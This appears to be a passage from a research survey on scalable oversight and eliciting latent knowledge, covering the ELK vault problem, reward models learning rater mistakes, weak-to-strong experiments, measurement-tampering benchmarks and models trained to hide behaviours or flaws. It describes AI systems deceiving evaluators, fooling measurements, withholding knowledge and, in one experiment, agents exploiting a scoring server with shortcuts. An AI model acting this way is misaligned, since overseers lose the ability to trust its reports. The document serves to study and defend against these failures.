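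The theorems cover feedback on an agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a model's internals to future work, so the theorems don't rule out methods that read activations. Activation oracles can still have a similar problem, because they can also score well in training by inferring answers from the nearby text. The reward for natural language autoencoders doesn't depend on any rater's opinion, but their descriptions can still leave out the important fact.

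### Applying the theorems to a reward model

The theorems are about systems that answer factual questions. To apply them to an evaluator trained on human labels, we treat the human rater as the theorems' evaluator and the trained evaluator as the agent. This takes little inference for a model that labels code as correct or faulty, which is nearly the example Friedl and colleagues use, but more for most reward models.

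A reward model is usually far from the best possible predictor of its raters. The Pick-a-Pic scorer matched users' choices about 70% of the time, so we shouldn't assume it had found every pattern in their mistakes. A reward model may also have no internal estimate of the hidden fact, in which case "honest" has no clear meaning for it. And a rater's choice between two images or answers reflects both what they believed and what they liked, rather than a judgment about any particular fact.

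A reward model will probably learn raters' predictable mistakes to the extent that it can detect the pattern. It may even learn mistakes too infrequent to count under the definition above. Suppose 50 samples have timing bugs and the reviewer passes 20 of them. Her most probable verdict on such a sample is still "faulty", so by that definition there is no learnable mistake. But a reward model outputs a probability, and it would learn to give these samples a 40% chance of being correct. A coding system trained on that score would get partial credit for bugs that deserve none.

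When another model trains on the learned evaluator's labels, the evaluator provides the reward. The model can then learn the evaluator's predictable errors, including errors that no human rater ever made.

### Better labels and better penalties

If simulation and translation agree on all the training data, developers can look for data on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault and try to fool a person watching. The operator knows what happened and can supply the correct label. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the watcher doesn't think of. A reporter that simulates this watcher gets the label wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 gets it right, but still fails when an AI system uses a weakness that no person could understand.

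AI assistants could help people understand more weaknesses, but a network may learn some things far more easily than any assistant could explain them. Imitative generalisation might produce notes that predict the camera footage very well without mentioning a diamond or a robber. People using those notes would still be unable to answer the question they cared about.

*Split Personality Training* uses a method similar to the vault operator's. It aims to train an honest persona, a second voice that reports what the main model is doing. The model that writes the training data has both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and information about which set produced each answer. A reviewer who read only the answer would lack this information, so simulating that reviewer would not reproduce the labels. This should help with the kinds of bias that developers know how to create. It gives less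 assurance about facts the developers don't know, and the same limit applies to benchmarks with planted hidden facts.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault story, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the organisers had listed so far, and the organisers then described new ones. The table gives some of the main strategies, including a few that earned only honourable mentions.

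| Strategy | Why it might favour translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that change with the predictor's state | A simulator gives the same answer for two situations that look identical | The reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that help predict human behaviour | A simulator contains a model of how people reason | Training finds a simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts |
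| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | Honest answers carry information about the state | The reporter sends coded information in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Require similar states to get similar answers | A simulator changes its answer abruptly when a false screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
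| Penalise reliance on many parts of the predictor | A simulator needs the whole predicted video, while the fact itself may come earlier in the calculation | A smaller part of the state may be enough to tell what people will believe |
| Train reporters alongside a series of stronger predictors | Each step needs only a small update to an honest reporter | A predictor may adopt a new way of representing the world, and simulation may be the easier addition |

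The counterexample about smaller parts of the state is less obvious than the others. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the robber controls the camera, the owner is certain to see nothing wrong, but it is not yet certain whether the diamond will disappear. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict the owner's belief can answer "safe" before the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond.

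*ELK Proposal* tries to make honesty useful to the predictor. The predictor has to do part of its thinking inside a model of a human mind, so it benefits from describing the situation in terms that this mind can work with. The same human model then gives the final answer. Evan Hubinger found that this could fail if the predictor showed the simulated human what imaginary extra cameras would see. The pictures would be accurate and helpful in ordinary cases, but a robber could fool the imaginary cameras too. The proposal's author accepted the counterexample and thought it 90% likely that every simple design has one.

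Other proposals train the model on labels from a series of better and better evaluators. Developers might collect labels from a person with a minute, a person with a day, and a team with AI assistants, and hope that the model generalizes from these to what is true. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model could instead learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than the best in the training data, who would still miss some tampering. Labelling each verdict with the quality of its evaluator doesn't clearly fix this. The model could learn how each kind of evaluator behaves, and developers would then be asking it for the verdict of a perfect evaluator, which never appeared in training.

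*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It trains a model under many levels of oversight quality, then aims to draw on what the model knows about an "ideal" evaluator when people use the model. Language models have an advantage over the reporter in the vault story because they have read a great deal about what careful judgment involves. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right. This makes success more plausible, but "what an ideal evaluator would say" could still come to mean what a very careful person would say without knowing the crucial fact.

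### Working out what the rater believed

Developers could try to interpret raters' mistakes correctly instead of trying to prevent them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose connecting each piece of feedback to what the rater believed had happened. If raters praised the robotic hand because they thought it was holding the object, the evaluator should learn that they like holding, and should give the hand no credit for blocking the camera's view.

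They treat a judgment as a sum over features, such as whether code works or has a security hole:

score given = Σ (weight of feature × how strongly the rater believed it was present)

true value = Σ (weight of feature × how strongly it was present)

The weights express what the rater cares about and are the same in both lines. A simplified version of their coding example, with invented scores, shows how this helps:

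| Sample | What the code is like | What the reviewer believed | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 5 |
| B | Works, has a security hole | Works | 5 |
| C | Works, has a security hole | Works, has a security hole | −5 |

With only A and B, a method that ignores the reviewer's beliefs would give security holes no weight, because B scored as well as A. A method that accounts for those beliefs would treat B as no evidence about holes and leave their weight undetermined. Adding C determines that weight. Working code is worth 5, so the hole must be worth −10, and the true value of B is −5. The method can infer this without anyone correcting the reviewer's mistake about B.

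Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible object can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that raters believed they saw. This condition is also necessary if developers know nothing beforehand about how much raters value each feature. Raters can make mistakes, but they have to notice each relevant feature at least sometimes, and in different enough combinations to separate its effect from the others. If reviewers only ever noticed security holes in code that also had syntax errors, and always in the same proportion, developers couldn't tell from the scores how much the reviewers minded each problem.

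The difficult part is knowing what raters believed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. To simulate the rater's beliefs, they would use a version of that model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version. Developers would fit the weights using this stand-in's representations, so that they can interpret the feedback correctly even when the rater was mistaken. They would then apply the same weights to the full model's representations to judge the object.

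They have not tested the proposal, and they call the choice of belief model its most speculative part. A prompt might change a model's answers without changing its internal representations, which would defeat the purpose. The theory also assumes that raters give exact scores. Ordinary choices between pairs determine scores only up to a constant, and that constant can distort the inferred values when objects differ in their total amount of features.

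A simpler version applies when raters lack information but not skill. Developers train the reward model using only what the raters saw, then give it all the information when they use it. For the robotic hand, the model would learn from the flat images and later use the hand's actual position. This keeps the model from connecting the raters' approval to facts outside their view during training. However, it still has to apply what it learned to a new kind of input, which could easily go wrong.

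The proof's condition is hard to meet for vectors and other unreadable states. A belief model cannot recover people's attitude to a feature that nobody has ever noticed, so if a vector represents a plan to deceive, raters must at some point have recognised such a plan in something they could read. The model must also represent the plan similarly in both cases.

### When simulation is what developers want

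In matters of taste, the rater's verdict is the fact the evaluator should predict. If the question is which of two pictures a user would prefer, Y and E are the same, so a learnable mistake is impossible. The annotator-specific judge PERSONAJUDGE is useful because it predicts one person's choices, including those most people would disagree with. Lang and Forré give the example of a child, Alice, whose scores for four stories show that she likes scary stories and unusual storytelling but dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. A story evaluator should predict her preferences even when they favour worse literature.

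Learning the prior also depends on simulation, because it needs a prediction of what people find plausible. Relaxed adversarial training instead needs a judge that estimates whether a network would actually misbehave, because a judge that only predicts whether people would be worried will pass any failure that looks harmless.

Many comparisons depend on both factual beliefs and taste. A patient who prefers a short, confident answer to a long, cautious one may like brevity or may wrongly believe that the confident answer is more accurate, and one vote doesn't show which. Developers could ask separately whether each claim is true and which answer the patient would prefer if both were true. They would want direct translation for the first question and rater simulation for the second.

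Some factual questions also depend on the rater's concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine raters who think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten guests catch flu at a party, "yes, there was miasma" is a fair translation of what happened, since the raters use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, "yes" would be wrong, though the raters might well have said it. To avoid such borderline cases, Christiano and colleagues concentrate on questions with an unambiguous answer. They argue that this may be enough if AI systems can keep people safe and leave harder questions of value for people to settle later. Whether a prediction of what people would decide has the same authority as their decision is a separate question.

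Unreadable states complicate even matters of taste. When a half-finished image looks like noise, developers want to know how the user would rate the finished picture, not the noise. The evaluator therefore has to predict correctly what the noise will turn into and simulate the user's taste.

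## How can the evaluator be tested where no human label exists?

Developers usually test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on cases that people can judge. Suppose people can read 20% of the cases an evaluator will score, and it is right on 95% of those. It is then right on at least 19% of all cases, since 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. It could be wrong on all the rest or right on all of them, so its overall accuracy lies anywhere from 19% to 99%. If r is the readable share and a is the accuracy on it:

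r × a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ r × a + (1 − r)

The limits are 1 − r apart, which is 80 percentage points here. Collecting a hundred times as many human labels would measure the 95% more precisely but barely narrow the range. To narrow it, developers need reason to think the evaluator also works on unreadable cases. For example, if they knew it was right on at least 70% of those cases, the lower limit would rise from 19% to 75%.

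### Agreement on readable cases

Accuracy is hard to establish even on the readable cases, because agreement with human evaluators varies a lot with the task. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, but the same model did much worse in AlpacaFarm.

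Simulated raters can also look more precise than they are. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its grades fell into only three distinct groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so developers probably learned very little from a rise from 6 to 9.

Tests at expert level are rarer. *EuroExec* (2026) used one frontier model to judge answers to executive decision problems, and the model showed the same biases that earlier work had found in AI judges. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that newer AI judges still have these biases.

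Some of the "human" labels in such tests come from models too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used 54 sets of code with reference scores for quality. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. If the judge and the calibrated model make the same mistakes, those mistakes will count as agreement.

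An average can also hide large differences between kinds of cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased when a judge is better on some parts of a test set than on others. Unreadable cases may be the most extreme example, because people can't check whether the judge does worse on them.

### Hiding the answer from the supervisors

Researchers can study missing labels by using questions that experts can answer and withholding the answers from everyone else. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in 2021. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and ordinary people do badly, and for which a model has much of the necessary knowledge but is unreliable. The ordinary people try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results at the end. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability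 lies between that of the two groups.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test, and questions from the QuALITY test about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

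| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, combining four people's votes | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. They did this by asking it for quotations, checking separate facts and restarting the conversation when an answer looked doubtful. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and, at first, five people per task. The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well alone, because the design requires people who lack the skill.

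The participants' overconfidence is more worrying for oversight. On 84 exam questions, the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the story questions, 89 answers had that confidence and 88% were right. If developers had used only these answers as training labels, about one in five exam labels and one in eight story labels would have been wrong, and developers would have had no way to tell which. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. That feedback would not be available for questions whose answers are unknown.

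Sandwiching can test a method of supervision, but only on questions that somebody can answer, which rules out asking about a vector whose meaning nobody knows. With a noisy image, developers could show it to supervisors, hide the finished picture, and then use that picture to grade their answers.

### Letting a weak model supervise a strong one

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. They then measured how much of the difference the weak labels had recovered:

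gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the result is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. If the strong model only copied its supervisor, it would also score 60%, and the result would be 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was particularly poor when the strong model had to learn human preferences about ChatGPT's answers, the task closest to training an evaluator.

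*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April 2026, went much further on a small scale by automating the research. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and recovered 0.97 of the gap within five days, for about $18,000.

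The best method also worked on maths and programming problems, while another did well on maths but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. That method had recovered 0.78 in the small experiment, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly, so this doesn't rule the method out. However, the small experiment's result has not yet been reproduced on a model people use.

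The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. They found shortcuts that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. On maths problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct. On code, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Developers who work with unreadable states have no server with the correct labels, so they could not search for a method in this way or easily catch such a shortcut.

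Some experiments of this kind lack correct labels even for the final evaluation. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), strong models scored slightly higher when trained on a weak model's labels than on human labels. Averaged over four subjects, they scored 55.8% or 56.6% with weak labels, depending on the method, and 53.9% with human labels. But those scores came from a learned preference model, which may simply have given higher scores to the style that models learn from weak labels.

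Burns and colleagues also point out two ways their test may be too easy. First, a strong language model's early training includes a lot of human work, so the model may already be able to do the task at a human level. Second, that training probably includes much less of the small model's mistakes, which makes them harder to imitate. A future model might be very familiar with human mistakes, and it would then learn to simulate human raters more easily than the strong models in these experiments learned to copy the small model.

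### Planting a fact that the evaluator can't see

Researchers can also build a test case with a hidden fact that they know but leave out of the training labels. They then check whether a method finds the fact or learns only the misleading evidence. This is the most direct test of the vault problem.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and code written for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes it. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the description, so all three measurements still look fine.

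The training data consisted of 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 examples without ground-truth labels. In 10% of those 20,000, every measurement was positive even though the diamond was gone. The researchers used ROC-AUC to score how well detection methods distinguished these cases from ones where the diamond was still there.

They built three more datasets on the same plan:

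- In a set of stories, an AI tries to meet a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive the auditors instead.
- In a set of edited texts, changes made for one reason can look like changes made for another.
- In a set of programs, a function may pass every test and still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and still passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

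One of the more successful methods looked for disagreement between measurements. If one measurement shows that the diamond is there and another shows that it isn't, something has probably interfered with them. A small classifier learned to recognise these cases from the model's internal state, in the hope that successful tampering would look similar to tampering that fooled only some of the measurements. It beat simple baselines on the diamonds, the stories and the edited texts.

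No method did much better than the baselines on the programs, which Roger and colleagues considered closest to a problem that developers would soon face. On the stories, some classifiers trained only on trusted examples ranked the fakes above the real cases, an error that no test on trusted examples would have revealed.

The stories also have a weakness as a test. GPT-4 wrote them, predicted what the auditors would find, and labeled whether the AI had really met its target, so the "true" labels in that dataset are also simulated judgments.

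### Models with a known habit of giving wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition questions with "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 68 as the answer to 23 + 45 for Alice and 78 for Bob. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

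They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. In the main test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scored them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles oversight, where people can label only easy cases where they trust the model but need judgments on hard cases where they don't trust it.

Averaged over the datasets, the best kind of probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 against the truth, while one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap, although its training data included no questions with Bob's name. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

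This is good evidence that a model can hold the right answer in a readable form while giving a wrong one. But several choices affected whether the probe found it:

- Probes on middle layers usually reported the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes reported what the model was about to answer. Alice's questions alone can't distinguish these, because the model answers her correctly.
- On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions lowered the average share of the gap recovered from 0.63 to 0.41.
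- A method that needs almost no labels recovered 0.54 when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 0.15 when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues chose which layer to probe using only Alice's questions. They took the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best probe's advantage over guessing. This makes the test fairer because developers could apply the same rule to a state that people cannot inspect, where they would have no labels for checking which layer's probe found the truth.

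They also tested a method that flags unusual responses without saying what the right answer is. It recorded how the probes on every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual their responses to a new question were. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a ROC-AUC of 0.95. The method did clearly worse on three datasets where training had hardly changed the model's answers, which suggests that it mostly detected the change in behaviour and not just Bob's name.

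The same design would suit a reward model. Developers could take code with known timing bugs, label it as a reviewer who always misses those bugs would, train a reward model on the labels, and see whether it approves new code with the same fault. This would show how readily their training method copies that mistake, but not which mistakes their real reviewers make.

### Checking that the planted fact is there

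The models in these early tests were small and their secrets fairly simple, and more recent work has concentrated on building harder cases. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess. Some tools that did well in isolation gave little help to an AI agent that had to choose which tools to use and interpret the results. A translator or probe that passes its own test may therefore add little to a full audit. The training method also mattered a good deal, since behaviours learned from examples were harder to find than those learned from documents describing them.

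A test model may barely show the hidden behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models against two conditions set in advance. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and to show it more often than an ordinary model did, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed, so a method that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

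*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful test model needs three properties. It should withhold information only when its overseer wouldn't find it anyway. It should keep withholding under pressure, because extracting information from a model that gives it up easily is little evidence that a method works. And it must retain the information it withholds, because otherwise a failure to recover that information is not evidence about the method.

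Finke and colleagues use models that look for security flaws in code. A smaller model stands in for the overseer and finds about 91% of the easy flaws but only 8% of the hard ones, while the stronger model finds 98% of the easy flaws and 71% of the hard ones. The researchers train the stronger model to report the easy flaws and hide the hard ones, then train it to resist repeated questioning and further training. Their best version resisted much better than earlier test models, though they don't expect it to resist every method.

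An AI judge checks whether the model still knows about a flaw by looking for it in the model's written reasoning, which the overseer never sees. A model that reasons in latent vectors would produce no such text, so researchers who planted a secret in one would need another way to show that the model still knew it.

### Changing the state and watching what happens

A vector can contain a hidden fact that doesn't affect what the model does. An evaluator that detects this fact could be right about the vector and still poorly explain how the model reached its answer. To find out what information in the vector a model uses, researchers change the vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

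Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* with two kinds of latent reasoning model, Coconut and CODI. Both produce six latent thoughts before answering, each feeding into the next. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these thoughts that looked like reasoning. When the task was to follow links through a network, Coconut seemed to explore several routes at once and then narrow them down. In arithmetic, researchers could decode CODI's thoughts into the intermediate results a person would write down.

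Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in a control model whose six "thoughts" were fixed learned tokens. The model never fed one thought into the next, so it could not be reasoning in the proposed way. Yet the control showed the same narrowing of routes as Coconut, and its tokens matched intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did.

They then removed the thoughts altogether and measured accuracy again:

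| Model | Following links, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, trained with its lessons in a different order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for following links. A version trained with a different lesson order did better at arithmetic without the thoughts. Nobody could have predicted these results from how readable the thoughts were.

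Removal alone can mislead, however, because a model may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran the model on one problem, replaced its internal state with the state from a different problem, and restored only the thoughts. They measured how far the model's predictions were from the original ones before and after:

share restored = 1 − (distance after restoring the thoughts / distance before)

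If the distance falls from 2.0 to 0.5, restoring the thoughts has brought back 75% of the original behaviour. In arithmetic, for most of the models, restoring all the thoughts together brought back more than restoring any single part of the state. In the link-following task, it brought back nothing. But when the researchers greatly amplified the directions in each thought that most affected the training penalty, Coconut's answers on that task changed far more often than when they amplified random directions. So the thoughts could influence the answer, although the model didn't normally need them.

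A classifier trained on outcomes might predict very accurately which chains of thoughts will end in a right answer, even on a task where deleting the thoughts has no effect. Its score could be useful for choosing answers, but developers would be wrong to treat it as a judgment of the model's reasoning.

Developers could test an evaluator by changing a state, recording how the evaluator's score changes, letting the model continue, and then having people judge the result or checking it against an answer key.

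| | The final result changes | The final result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The score changes** | The evaluator tracks something that matters, provided both move in the same direction | The evaluator responds to something the model doesn't use |
| **The score stays the same** | The evaluator misses something that matters | The change was harmless, or too small to tell |

This test is one of the better options for vectors because it needs no human label for the state. It does need a readable result, so it would miss a plan that affects behaviour only much later, or only on inputs that nobody can produce. Altered states may also be unlike any the model reaches by itself, a limit that Aswal and colleagues note. Most of their experiments used versions of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

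### Asking experts only what they can rule out

Some objects are too large or varied for any one person to understand, although many people understand a part. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a heart specialist who can't identify an illness but is sure it isn't heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from many such partial answers.

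Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. Developers pick an expert at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the developers have an ordinary label, and if the expert says no, they have ruled out one answer.

A system that is right always avoids the option that was ruled out. A system that is wrong also avoids it most of the time, since only one of the K − 1 wrong options was ruled out. If A is the system's accuracy, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option is

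q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2) / (K − 1)

which gives

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If a system avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time on questions with four options, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This estimate is correct on average, even though no expert knew the answers.

Each partial label contains little information, however. To match the precision of one ordinary label, developers need 1 + (K − 2)/A partial labels, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about four when there are four options and the system is 70% accurate, but 71 when there are 16 options and it is 20% accurate. Yin and colleagues had this problem with Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the model they tested was right only about a fifth of the time. The estimate from partial labels had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for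 a much smaller number of ordinary labels. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, reduced the standard deviation to 6.5.

They also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, so partial answers can support training as well as testing.

However, no doctors or analysts took part. The researchers generated the experts' replies from existing answer keys, so every reply was correct. Real experts will make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. An error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimate by 3 points when there are 4 options and by 15 points when there are 16.

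The method could help with huge objects that divide into familiar parts. When a large service fails, for example, each team of engineers may be able to rule out its own component. We could then score an evaluator that names the faulty component without anyone understanding the whole service. But if the evaluator only approves or rejects, an expert can't rule out one option without knowing the answer. And a latent vector has no familiar part for a specialist to rule out.

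### Correcting the evaluator with a human sample

Developers often care more about an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, than about any single verdict. An evaluator can score every answer cheaply, but the average will be wrong if its scores tend to be too high or too low. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to correct the average with a small set of human labels.

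Suppose an evaluator approves 80% of 100,000 answers. People then check 500 other answers from the same source, chosen at random, and approve 74%, while the evaluator approves 82% of those 500. It was too generous by 8 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 80 − 8, or 72%. The general form, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

estimate = λ × (evaluator's average on the unlabelled cases) + average of (human verdict − λ × evaluator's verdict) on the labelled cases

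The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the evaluator. When λ is 0, the estimate is the plain human average. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, however biased the evaluator is.

A good evaluator makes the estimate more precise. If there are plenty of unlabelled cases and λ has its best value, developers can reach the same precision with 1 − ρ² times the number of human labels they would need without the evaluator, where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and people's. At a correlation of 0.7, 500 labels with the evaluator give the same precision as about 980 without it.

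The saving is smaller when the evaluator judges a model as good as itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly, and the evaluator is right about 99% of those answers. At best, the evaluator rejects all the wrong answers, which are 1% of the total, and wrongly rejects another 1%, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.495, so developers would need 505 labels instead of 1,000. An evaluator that is better than the model can save more, but developers who want to oversee the strongest models often won't have one.

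The correction works for any evaluator, but it assumes that the labelled cases represent the rest, and unreadable states break this assumption. Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 states, and people can read only 2,000 of them. The evaluator approves 90% of the readable states and 90% of the unreadable ones. People check a sample of the readable states and approve 88%, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 88%. If a perfect judge would approve only half of the unreadable states, the true approval rate is 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 50%, or 57.6%.

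The estimate is 30 points too high, and checking more readable states would only make developers more confident in it. In general:

error in the estimate = (1 − r) × (correction needed on readable cases − correction needed on unreadable cases)

In the example, the corrections are −2 and −40 points, which differ by 38, and 0.8 × 38 = 30.4. The formula can't supply the second correction because the human sample contains no unreadable states.

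Some states that people cannot read can still be included in the sample, because people can judge the finished picture or final answer that each one leads to. The corrected estimate would then describe how well the states turn out on average, which is often what developers want to know. This method doesn't work for a set of notes trillions of words long, because the notes don't lead to a short result that people can read.

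### What a clean audit proves

A simple random audit can put an upper limit on how often an evaluator is wrong. If its error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding none therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When an audit finds no errors, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks. Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks without an error, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

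An audit of this size can easily miss rare but serious errors. If the evaluator approves something dangerous in 20 of 100,000 verdicts, 300 random checks have only a 6% chance of including any of those 20. Developers can improve the odds by checking suspicious cases more often, but then they need to know what makes a case suspicious.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them would need about 600 clean checks to support the same 1% limit. If the auditor always misses one kind of error, no number of checks will reveal it.

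Finally, the limit applies only to the cases from which the developers drew the sample. If people could read only 20% of the cases, 300 checks that found no errors would put the error rate below 1% for those cases, but the rate across all cases could still be as high as 80%.

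## How do the evaluator's errors grow?

An audit that finds no errors in 300 random checks puts an evaluator's error rate below about 1%. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates 1% of a model's answers, and developers keep the highest-scoring of 300 answers. There is a 95% chance that the 300 include an overrated answer, and it may well be the one they keep. Selecting by score can therefore make errors far more common among the kept answers than in a random sample.

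Errors can also build up when developers stack evaluators. For example, one model learns from human choices and labels data for a second, which then helps judge a third. Each level adds mistakes. Checking can remove some of these mistakes if the checkers don't all make the same ones.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose the true quality of objects follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an evaluator's score is the true quality plus a random error. The error has variance 0.25 on readable objects and 4 on unreadable ones, where the evaluator had no human labels to learn from. The best estimate of an object's quality is then

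expected quality = score / (1 + error variance)

A score of 2 on a readable object implies an expected quality of 2/1.25, or 1.6, while a score of 4 on an unreadable object implies 4/5, or 0.8. A program that compares only scores picks the unreadable object, even though that object's expected quality is half as high.

Searching through more objects doesn't help. The top scorer among 1,000 readable objects would score about 3.6 and have a true quality of about 2.9. If the program can also choose from 1,000 unreadable objects, the winner will almost certainly be one of those, with about twice the score (7.2) and half the true quality (1.4).

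Developers could convert every score to an expected quality before comparing objects, but they would need to know the error variance on unreadable objects. Human checks can measure only the variance on readable objects, which is 0.25. If developers used that figure, they would convert a score of 4 to an expected quality of 3.2, and the program would still choose the wrong object.

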